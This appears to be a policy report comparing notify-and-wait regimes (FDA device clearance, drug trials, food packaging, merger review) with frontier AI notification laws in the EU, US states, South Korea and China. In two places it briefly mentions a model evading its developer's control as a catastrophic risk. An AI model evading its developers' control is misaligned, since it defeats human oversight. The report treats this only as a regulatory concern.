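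If a deadline counts only the regulator's days, the regulator has a reason to send a letter when time is short. Since 2012, the user-fee agreements have included a second goal, intended to correct for this, for total time, which FDA and the companies share. Trunzo (2025), in a statement for the device industry's trade association AdvaMed, says the negotiators added this goal with patients' access to devices in mind.

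For this second goal, FDA reports an average of 127 days for fiscal 2023, just inside the goal of 128, and 139 days for fiscal 2024, well outside the goal of 124. Most of this increase came from a change in the formula, which is described in notes to FDA's figures. The 2023 average left out every notice with a single hold of more than 180 days, and then the slowest 5% of the rest. The 2024 average left out only the slowest 2% and the fastest 2%. Without these exclusions, the device center's averages were 141 days and 144 days. Anyone who writes a time limit into a notice rule should also specify how to calculate the time taken.

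The goal for fiscal 2025 is 112 days, and the FDA seems likely to miss it by a wide margin. A draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would reset the goal to 128 days and then lower it to 112, MedTech Dive reports.

Even with these caveats, FDA's record is far better than EPA's. Both agencies must reach an affirmative determination, but FDA handles more than twenty times as many full notices and is rarely a year late. Its fee income probably helps, as does the narrower question its reviewers answer.

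Zuckerman, however, argued in *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI* that 510(k) fees are too small to pay for reviews that are both thorough and fast, so FDA needs either higher fees or more time. Higher fees would burden some companies, since 51% of 510(k) filers qualify as small businesses, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Zuckerman proposes waiving fees for the smallest companies. Trunzo, from the industry's side, does agree with critics that paying a fee should never guarantee approval.

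### A hip implant and its 95 ancestors

The best-known study of a predicate chain is *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013). It covers DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. The study used FDA's records to trace the hip's predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 devices going back more than five decades. DePuy had obtained clearance for the ASR XL without a clinical trial of the device.

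The ASR XL's oldest ancestors included metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons largely stopped using these during the 1970s because many came loose and hips with a plastic socket did better. Later devices changed the shape of the cup, the size of the ball, the materials and the way the implant attached to bone. Each manufacturer had to show only that its device was close enough to the predicates named in its notice. The test did not require anyone to compare the ASR XL with those earliest hips, or to study in patients how its combination of features would perform.

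Such a chain can go wrong even if every review is competent. Suppose, hypothetically, that each new device fails 10% more often than its predicate. After seven generations the failure rate has almost doubled (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95). Each increase would be hard to catch, because a trial would need about 31,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 5.5%.

DePuy recalled the ASR XL in August 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. Cobalt and chromium released as the metal parts wore could damage the surrounding tissue. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, later cited metal-on-metal hips as a case where failing to appreciate the differences between versions had disastrous effects on patients.

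The FDA's 2014 guidance tightened the rules on combining predicates. A company may cite several, but it may not take the intended use from one and the technology from another that has a different intended use. This rule would probably not have stopped the ASR XL, because the earlier devices in its predicate chain were also meant to replace hip joints.

What mattered more was an exception in the 1976 law, which let class III (highest-risk) device types already on the market keep using the 510(k) route until FDA called for premarket approval. Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, and FDA did not call for premarket approval of them until 2016. A rule with a lighter track for existing products needs a closing date for that track.

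### What the safety studies found

Ardaugh and colleagues chose a device that had already failed, so their study can't show how often predicate chains lead to failed devices. The broader evidence comes from an expert review the FDA commissioned and from studies of recalls.

FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, to examine the program. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the resulting committee report, concluded that clearance was not a finding of safety and effectiveness. FDA had never systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices to which the chains of equivalence led back, so equivalence to them was little evidence that a new device was safe or effective. The committee recommended replacing the program with a new system that would combine review before sale with better monitoring afterwards. It did not conclude that cleared devices were generally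 unsafe, and said the available data were too poor to tell.

FDA kept the program. Its undated reply to critics, *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, says that FDA considers safety and effectiveness in every equivalence decision and that the average 510(k) has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. The added length answers the complaint that companies submit too little, but not the committee's objection about the earliest devices in the chain of predicates. FDA's stronger point is that it can stop companies from using a bad type of device as a predicate. It has removed 1,758 devices from eligibility since 1976, 84% of them since 2012.

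*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined all 113 class I recalls from 2005 to 2009. Class I is FDA's most serious recall category, for products that could cause serious injury or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through the 510(k) route and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. The paper concluded that FDA was using the lighter 510(k) review for devices that could kill people.

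The study supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that 510(k) devices are more likely to be recalled. If 98% of reviewed devices take the 510(k) route, as Shapiro estimates, then 71% of serious recalls is less than their proportional share. On these figures, the rate of serious recalls is roughly 13 times higher for devices with premarket approval: (19/2) ÷ (71/98) ≈ 13. That doesn't show that 510(k) review works better, because premarket approval covers the devices whose failure is most dangerous, such as heart valves, and these would have more class I recalls under any system of review.

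A later study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023), used a better comparison. It identified 156 devices with a 510(k) clearance and a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be traced, 56 (44%) relied on a predicate that had itself had a class I recall. The study also matched recalled predicates with similar ones that had no such recall, and the recalled predicates were about six times as likely to have a descendant with a class I recall.

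Part of that difference may reflect inherently risky products, such as pumps and ventilators, because matching is never perfect. But a regulator can treat a recalled predicate as a warning sign and ask for more evidence without knowing the cause. In September 2023, the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that companies avoid predicates with design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems.

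FDA's main statistical reply is that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices are subject to a class I or class II recall in any year, and that the number of recalls has stayed low for more than a decade. Class II covers problems that are less likely to cause serious harm. The annual figure is less reassuring for devices that stay in use for a long time, because at a constant 2% a year, about 18% of devices (1 − 0.98^10) would have at least one recall within ten years. Recall figures also include only problems that somebody has noticed, and noticing the problems with the ASR XL took years and depended on foreign registries.

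On this evidence, most cleared devices cause no known serious problem, and comparison with a predicate works reasonably well for familiar products. It works worst for products that differ greatly from the earlier devices in their chain of predicates, or when those earlier devices were themselves poor. Whoever designs a notice for AI models, which change much faster than hip implants, would have to consider whether a similar test could work.

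### Changes after clearance

Companies revise their devices constantly, and the FDA would need far more staff to review every revision. Its regulations require a new 510(k) only for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. The company itself decides whether a change meets this standard. If it decides that no new notice is necessary, it records its reasons and goes ahead, and the FDA might not see the record until an inspection.

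A company can file a shorter "Special" 510(k) for some changes that need a notice. It compares the revised device with the earlier version. FDA aims to decide these within 30 days. FDA reports that Special 510(k)s made up 479 of the 3,529 notices it accepted in fiscal 2024.

Even 30 days is awkward for machine-learning software, which its developer may want to retrain repeatedly on new data. In December 2022 Congress created another option, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes in its original notice, and FDA reviews them along with the device. If FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without filing again.

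FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

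The maker of a program that detects strokes on scans from one brand of scanner might plan to extend it to a second brand, and commit to testing the retrained program on a set number of new scans and requiring a minimum accuracy. The maker can release the program at once if it passes, but cannot release it under the plan if it fails. The plan could not cover a new purpose, such as detecting tumors, because the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

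A series of authorized updates could still make a device very different from the version FDA reviewed. Under the 2022 law, a company that wants to use the device as a predicate can cite only the version FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan.

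## Regimes where silence still lets the applicant proceed

Congress ended deemed clearance for medical devices in 1990 and for new chemicals in 2016, but kept it in at least three other regimes. Unless the government acts first, a company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing, sell a new food-packaging material after 120 days, and complete most large mergers after 30 days. All three regimes have other safeguards besides the waiting period, and these are much of the reason deemed clearance has lasted.

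### Experimental drugs

To test a new drug on people, a company or researcher (the sponsor) files an investigational new drug application (IND) with FDA. Shipping an unapproved drug is normally illegal. According to *Investigational New Drug Application* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rules, an IND in effect exempts the drug from premarket approval so that the sponsor can ship it for the trial. FDA's silence therefore permits only the trial, and the sponsor still needs full approval before selling the drug.

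An IND takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, or earlier if FDA says so, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way.

The sponsor has to file a good deal of evidence. Animal and laboratory studies come first, and FDA describes them as the scientific and safety basis for moving to humans. The sponsor adds data on how it makes the drug and what the product contains, then the protocol, which is the detailed plan of the trial. For a Phase 1 trial, the earliest kind and usually limited to 20 to 80 people, the main grounds for a hold are that:

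- participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the doctors running the trial are not qualified;
- the brochure that tells those doctors about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application contains too little information to assess the risks.

In later phases FDA can also object that the trial's design is clearly too poor to meet its stated objectives.

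The last ground in the list does the most to make the default tolerable, because it lets FDA stop a trial when the sponsor's data are incomplete, without having to show that the drug is dangerous. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) lists product quality problems and the need for more safety data among the common triggers for a hold.

A hold also takes effect at once. When FDA wrote the current rules in 1987, one commenter wanted most holds to take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. FDA answered that it had designed the procedure for reviewers with little time, since a trial may begin after 30 days and the sponsor may then change its direction or scope significantly. Under the old chemicals law, by contrast, a company could suspend EPA's order by contesting it. Once the sponsor has answered every point in a hold, FDA has 30 days to respond. If the agency misses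 that deadline, its silence no longer lets the trial proceed, and the hold remains until FDA lifts it.

FDA's drug center receives about 1,500 initial INDs a year, and in fiscal 2013 it put about 9% of them on hold. Rates are higher for unusual products. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers all 739 INDs for plant-based drugs that FDA received through 2020, and about a quarter were on hold or withdrawn at the end of the first 30 days. The 9% doesn't include withdrawals, so the real gap is probably smaller. Published figures for cell and gene therapies give the number of holds but not the rate. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports that holds fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, while two members of Congress were complaining that FDA used holds for problems it could have settled by talking to the sponsor.

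Actual silence seems uncommon. In the botanical study, FDA told sponsors it was safe to proceed in 69% of the cancer applications and 58% of the others. The 30-day default mostly forces FDA to reach a view by a deadline.

The trial also needs approval from an institutional review board (an ethics committee independent of the sponsor) and informed consent from each participant. The rules waive the consent requirement for some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. The sponsor of such a trial cannot proceed on FDA's silence and needs its written authorization, under a provision that CustomsMobile reprints.

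FDA relies on sponsors' reports to know when to suspend a trial. Sponsors must tell FDA within 7 days about an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and within 15 days about other serious unexpected ones. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. FDA then found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier participants. Timely reports might have prevented his death. In January 2000, FDA halted the other gene therapy trials run by the same institute.

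Sponsors who complain about speed mainly object to the time before the 30 days start. In April 2026 the FDA commissioner put the average time from a request for a preliminary meeting to the go-ahead at about 380 days, against 220 in China, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). The 30-day wait is about 8% of the American figure. A pilot program that FDA opened in 2026 tries to shorten the rest by letting sponsors submit each part of the application when it is ready. Outside institutions advise on the parts, but FDA makes every decision (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The 30 days begin only when the last part arrives, and reviewers will have read much of the evidence by then.

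### Food packaging

Congress moved the rules for food packaging in the opposite direction from those for devices and chemicals. Until the late 1990s, the maker of a new plastic, coating or adhesive that might leak into food generally had to petition FDA for a regulation permitting it and wait for the agency to issue one. The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 replaced most of these petitions with a food-contact notification. The notification takes effect 120 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA determines within that time that the company has not shown the use to be safe.

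The company may proceed if FDA does not object, but it still bears the burden of proving that the substance is safe. The standard is a reasonable certainty among competent scientists that the substance is not harmful as used. FDA has sufficient grounds to object if the notification leaves its scientists unsure.

A notification describes the substance, how the company makes it, and how much of it migrates into food. From the migration data the company estimates how much people will eat, and FDA's guidance asks for more toxicity testing as that amount rises:

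| Estimated concentration in the diet | Toxicity tests FDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 parts per billion | None, only a review of what is already known |
| 0.5 to 50 parts per billion | Laboratory tests for genetic damage |
| 50 parts per billion to 1 part per million | Genetic tests, plus feeding studies in two animal species |
| 1 part per million or more | The company must normally file a petition and wait for a decision |

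Under the rule in the bottom row, a company cannot use the deemed-clearance track for the substances people would eat most of, and must petition FDA instead. The cutoff for pesticide-like substances is a fifth of the cutoff for other substances. A company must also petition if there is a cancer study that FDA has not reviewed and that is not clearly negative.

FDA receives few notifications, about 100 a year. It numbers them in sequence and had passed 2,000 by the early 2020s, after two decades. Its public inventory lists the notifications that took effect but omits those that companies withdrew, so it doesn't show how often companies withdraw. They have good reason to do so when FDA raises a problem, because they can then file again without a formal objection on record.

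Congress attached two further conditions. A notification covers only the company that filed it and that company's customers, so a competitor has to file its own. The program also may not operate in a year when Congress appropriates less than a set minimum for it, so silence does not count as permission when the money for reviewers falls short. Neither the old chemicals law nor the 1976 device law had a similar funding safeguard.

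Even so, FDA cleared some substances it later regretted, including a group of PFAS used to make paper wrappers resistant to grease. In 2020, after FDA scientists found signs in rodent studies that a compound in some of these products lingered in the body, their makers agreed to phase them out over three years. In January 2025, with greaseproofing PFAS off the market, FDA declared 35 notifications no longer effective. FDA had reviewed these substances, so the problem did not come from letting applicants proceed by default. But the example shows how slowly permission can be withdrawn when a product is already in wide use, since more than four years passed between the warning and the formal end of the permissions.

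### Mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. Previously, companies often merged before officials had looked at the deal. Officials could still sue, but courts were reluctant to break up a combined company, which supporters of the Act compared to unscrambling an omelet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

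The companies usually have to wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. The two agencies use this period to screen the deal, and one of them takes the case if it looks worth investigating. Before the period ends, that agency can issue a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies then have to wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied. The length of the wait therefore depends partly on how quickly they comply, and the two sides can agree to extend it. In the first half of 2026, investigations with a second request lasted about eight months on average if the agency closed them without a statement and just under ten if it announced an outcome, according to the law firm Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement*.

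When the waiting period ends, the companies may merge unless the agency has gone to court. Neither agency can block a merger on its own authority during that period. It has to persuade a federal judge. WilmerHale's *The FTC's Henkel/A-Paint Challenge* (2026) explains that the side that loses the first ruling, on a preliminary injunction, usually gives up or appeals. In the Henkel case, the FTC sought a permanent injunction instead. It won in August 2026, stopping Henkel, the owner of Loctite, from buying Liquid Nails (Cooley, *FTC Court Win Blocks Henkel's Acquisition of Liquid Nails*, 2026).

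Most deals never get near a court. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* gives these figures for fiscal 2025:

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions reported | 2,006 | |
| Eligible for a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Assigned to one agency for a first investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request issued | 41 | 2.1% |

The agencies took action against 18 mergers that year, including two that the companies did not have to report. Only five of the 18 led to a contested lawsuit when the agency acted. In the others, the companies settled, restructured the deal or abandoned it. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* (Robinson, 2026) gives a preliminary count of 2,555 reported transactions for fiscal 2026, though the previous year's final count was 4.5% lower than its preliminary one.

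A surge in filings in 2021 shows how deemed clearance works when the caseload is heavy. Reported transactions more than doubled in a year, from 1,637 to 3,520, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The next year there were 3,152 transactions and 47 second requests, and the share receiving one had fallen to 1.6%, from 3.0% before the surge. The additional deals may have been mostly harmless, or the agencies may have had only enough staff for roughly 50 to 60 in-depth investigations a year and let the rest proceed. The figures are consistent with both explanations. If each deal had needed explicit approval, the surge would have produced a visible queue.

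### The 2025 merger form

The agencies tried to learn more at the start through a new notification form, which took effect on February 10, 2025. Companies had to give more information about who controls them, their supply relationships, products in development and earlier acquisitions. The FTC estimated that the form would raise the average time to prepare a filing from 37 hours to 68.

The new form is no longer mandatory because a federal district court in Texas vacated it on February 12, 2026. The appeals court refused to restore it while the FTC appealed. In May the appeals court paused the case until December 31 at the agencies' request (Baker Botts' *FTC Delays Ongoing HSR Litigation Leaving Current Form in Place* (2026)). Companies now use the older form but may still file on the new one. The agencies said in their request that they expected to issue an updated rulemaking by the end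 of the year (Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026)).

The court's reasoning should worry anyone who plans to let an agency decide what an AI notice must contain. The Act lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a merger. The court read this as requiring the FTC to show that the new form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs, which one official estimate put at $139.3 million a year. It noted that the FTC had not named any illegal merger in 46 years that the form would have caught, and that 92% of reported deals prompted no investigation. The Congressional Research Service adds that the court faulted the FTC for not considering cheaper options, such as better-aimed second requests. A new AI regulator would find the cost-benefit test even harder to meet because it would have no past cases to cite. Congress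 could avoid the problem by listing the required contents in the law.

### What the three have in common

| | Drug trials | Food packaging | Mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a year | About 1,500 at the drug center | About 100 | About 2,000 |
| Evidence in the notice | Animal tests, manufacturing data, trial plan | Chemistry, migration, toxicity tests scaled to exposure | Business documents, with far more on request |
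| Ground for stopping it | Unreasonable risk, or too little information | Safety not shown | Likely harm to competition, shown in court |
| Can the harm be undone? | Not for the person injured, but few are exposed | Sales can stop, but persistent chemicals remain | With difficulty |
| Power after the wait | Suspend the trial immediately | End the permission | Sue to undo the merger |

These regimes all give the regulator a way to respond when it lacks information. FDA can object to a drug trial or a packaging material because the data are inadequate, and the merger agencies can extend the wait until they have the documents. EPA had no comparably easy option before 2016. Low volume can't explain why these regimes still let the applicant proceed on silence, since the merger agencies handle about twenty times as many notices as the food-packaging reviewers.

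However, three surviving regimes are limited evidence, and the 510(k) program doesn't fit the pattern well. FDA could refuse a device for lack of data and had powers over devices already on sale, yet Congress still ended deemed clearance. These conditions may be necessary but not sufficient for a rule that lets applicants proceed after silence to last.

### How frontier AI compares

The condition on volume would be easy to meet, because the 5 to 20 notices a year estimated earlier are fewer than any of these regulators receives. But the rate of intervention would probably be higher than the low rate seen in mergers, because an AI rule would cover only the largest projects. Among mergers worth more than $10 billion, the agencies issued second requests in 4 of 19 cases (21%), ten times the overall rate.

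A training run does not meet the condition on evidence. It resembles a drug trial more than a sale, because the developer is running an experiment to find out what it will get. But a drug sponsor has results from animal tests, and regulators have decades of experience comparing such results with what later happened to people. The developer in the running example could offer results from smaller models and from its previous one, which are useful but a weaker guide to a model that may have abilities its predecessors lacked. A notice before release or internal deployment comes closer to meeting the condition.

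The developer can save a partly trained model, stop the chips and resume later, at a cost of $9.6 million for each idle day. In that respect, a training run is easier to stop safely than many drug trials, where ending treatment can itself hurt a patient. But harm is reversible only while the weights are secure and nobody is using the unfinished model for real work. It is no longer reversible once thieves copy the weights or the developer publishes them. A Phase 1 trial also limits the damage by enrolling only a few dozen people, and a training run has no similar limit.

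The fallback powers would have to come from new law, and copying the older ones would not be enough. If the developer had 7 days to report a dangerous test result, as drug sponsors do for a life-threatening reaction, the run could add about 1.2 × 10^26 operations before the regulator learned of the result, more than the usual threshold for a whole frontier model. Penalties would also need to be larger. In fiscal 2025 the maximum for breaking the merger waiting period was $53,088 a day, about 0.6% of what the example developer spends on chips each day. Over a 100-day, $960 million run, that would total only $5.3 million. Such fines can add up when violations last for years. The Justice Department accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents in its merger filings and sometimes not filing at all, and a proposed settlement would cost it $250 million.

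Participants in drug trials have also consented to the risk, and when they can't consent, FDA's silence no longer permits the trial. The people whom a dangerous AI model might harm haven't consented either. Shoppers don't consent to the chemicals in packaging, and Congress still accepts silence there, but only below a set level of exposure. On these precedents, deemed clearance in AI is easiest to justify for a training run whose weights stay secure and which the regulator can halt on any day, and much harder to justify for releasing the weights.

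## Notification duties for frontier AI now in force, and why they impose no wait

The European Union, California and South Korea already require frontier developers to report to the government or the public, and New York and Illinois will follow on January 1, 2027. Officials may learn of a model before training starts or only on the day of release. In all five places the developer may go ahead whether or not anyone has read what it filed. China makes companies wait before offering a chatbot to the public, but its procedure works like a licence.

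### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing "systemic risk". *Article 52* of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

For a large run, the second trigger nearly always comes first. Developers allocate chips well in advance and can forecast the total compute, so the Commission's guidelines extend the duty to the planning phase, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. The example run would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 14 hours and finish at more than 170 times the threshold, so its developer could hardly claim to have found out during training. If the developer commits to the run a month ahead,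 it must notify the Commission before training starts. If it commits on the day training begins, it can lawfully notify the Commission two weeks into the run, when the run has already used 2.4 × 10^26 operations and cost $134 million.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, and the developer may add arguments that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer those arguments. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer's extra safety duties end only when the Commission tells it that its arguments have been accepted. If the Commission doesn't answer, those duties continue, but the developer can keep training and can release the model.

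These duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market only if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own AI research does not clearly meet either condition.

More detailed reports come through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part on safety and security, while Meta has declined. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list two documents that signatories send to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company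 manages risk in general, and the Model Report covers one model.

Under the Code, a company must finalize its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The Model Report is due by the day of release. A company acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version at once, so the AI Office may not receive the full report until three weeks after release.

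The Code also recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before its release. This period is the closest thing in EU practice to a waiting period, but it is only a recommendation, the evaluators include the company's own staff, and no official has to decide anything when it ends.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not require developers to give notice that they are about to start training.

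Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models in-house, unless it tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control.

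The developer must publish the second report on its own website "before, or concurrently with" release, and state officials have no right to an earlier copy. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments in the report and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

The example developer could therefore complete all 100 days of training without filing anything in California about the run. If it used a half-trained model internally and assessed the danger, the state might not receive a summary of that assessment for three months, almost the length of the run.

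New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 in a form stricter than the final version. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley.

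The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the bar on release and follows SB 53 closely, including the rule that the report may appear on the day of release. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Under the amended Act, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, the amount the example developer spends on chips every nine seconds. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It need not mention any model, and it normally lasts two years. Because the Act gives the state no ground for refusing the statement, this is a registration requirement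 rather than a licence. The pathogen program, by contrast, uses the word "registration" for its approvals.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires nearly the same release report and a disclosure statement that companies renew every year. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act and does not clear individual models. Levi and colleagues also list a $100 million compute-cost test and a 100-person harm threshold for New York, but neither appears in the amended text of New York's law.

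| Stage | EU | California | New York and Illinois, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | Notice within two weeks of knowing the run will pass 10^25 FLOP | Nothing | Company's disclosure statement must be on file |
| Internal use | No separate report | Summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | Same as California, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
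| Release | Model Report by release day, with up to 15 business days' grace (Code signatories) | Public report by release day | Public report by release day |
| Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code signatories) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 covers systems whose training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by decree. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act lets the ministry decide when the results are due and does not make training or release conditional on submitting them.

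A separate article requires companies to tell users, rather than the regulator, in advance that a product uses generative AI. The minister can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

### The federal reporting rule that ended in 2025

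The US federal government briefly required developers to report training runs in advance. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, models above 10^26 FLOP. These companies had to report planned training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that reached 10^20 operations a second. The example developer's cluster, at 2 × 10^20, is twice that size.

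In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have reported any covered activity under way or planned for the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Training could have continued in the meantime, and the proposal gave Commerce no power to object.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule. No general federal duty to report training runs has replaced it, and Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, only invites developers to share models with the government before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that most state bills still use the order's 10^26 threshold.

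### China's filing system

China is the hardest case for the claim that no current duty imposes a wait, though its written rules appear to require only notification. Under Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The filing procedure comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after the service starts. The Cyberspace Administration of China then has 30 working days to register a complete filing.

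Before releasing a large public chatbot, companies submit the assessment to the provincial office, which passes it to the national one, and wait for the filing to be accepted. Baidu had offered Ernie Bot to invited users since March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, once it had official clearance. Several other companies launched their chatbots at the same time.

The assessment also has pass marks. Under a technical document from February 2024, companies were to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. The model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those and refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. By the end of 2024 the national office had accepted 302 services.

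In practice, then, China's process requires approval. A company that hears nothing has to keep waiting, because there is no deadline after which it may launch anyway. China does impose a wait, but without the fixed length that defines a notify-and-wait rule.

The procedure also begins late, because the 2023 measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The example developer could therefore train its model there and use it in-house without this filing. The procedure has a different aim, too. The technical document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "socialist core values", and covers what a chatbot tells the public much more than whether a model could escape its developer's control.

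| Duty | Advance notice? | Wait? | Objection? | Silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the developer plans the run early enough | No | Not to the notice, though the Commission can restrict the model under separate powers | The developer proceeds, with safety duties |
| California SB 53 | Not for training; release report may come on the day | No | No | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Of the company, not of each model | No | No | Nothing |
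| Illinois Act (from 2027) | Of the company, not of each model | No | No | Nothing |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Not required by the Act | No | Only an order to correct a violation | Nothing |
| China, public services | Yes, in practice | Yes, with no fixed end in practice | The authorities can decline to accept the filing | The company keeps waiting |

### What officials can do after a notice

Of the regulators that impose no wait, the European Commission has by far the strongest powers. It has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since August 2, 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model for testing, by a deadline it sets, including the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. *Article 93* of the Act lets it request safety measures if the tests raise a serious and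 substantiated concern, or ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the company has infringed the Act. It therefore can't use this power against a developer that has followed every rule, even if the model is alarming. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it must first give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

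These market powers don't expressly include stopping a training run, but they may not come as late as they seem to. If the example developer gives notice when it commits to the run, the Commission has more than 100 days before release, longer than the original waiting periods for new chemicals and medical devices. However, the early notice contains little about risk, and the Model Report, which covers risk, may not arrive until release day. The Commission could close this gap by demanding access during training. Otherwise, it would learn most of what it needs after the model is out, and a recall does little once people have downloaded the weights.

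American state officials have much weaker powers. In California the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a report, makes misleading statements, hides an incident or breaks its own published safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what the example developer spends on chips in two and a half hours. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. None of the three laws lets an official halt a release because the model looks dangerous.

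However, a developer's duty to follow its own framework could make a voluntary wait legally binding. If Anthropic put its 14-day wait into its California framework, breaking that wait would be a violation. The company could still change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A government can also use other laws. According to CSIS, the US government used export controls on June 12, 2026 to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Washington can therefore act forcefully without an AI statute, but export controls govern who may access a technology and don't establish a routine review of each new model before anyone uses it.

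### Why there is no waiting period

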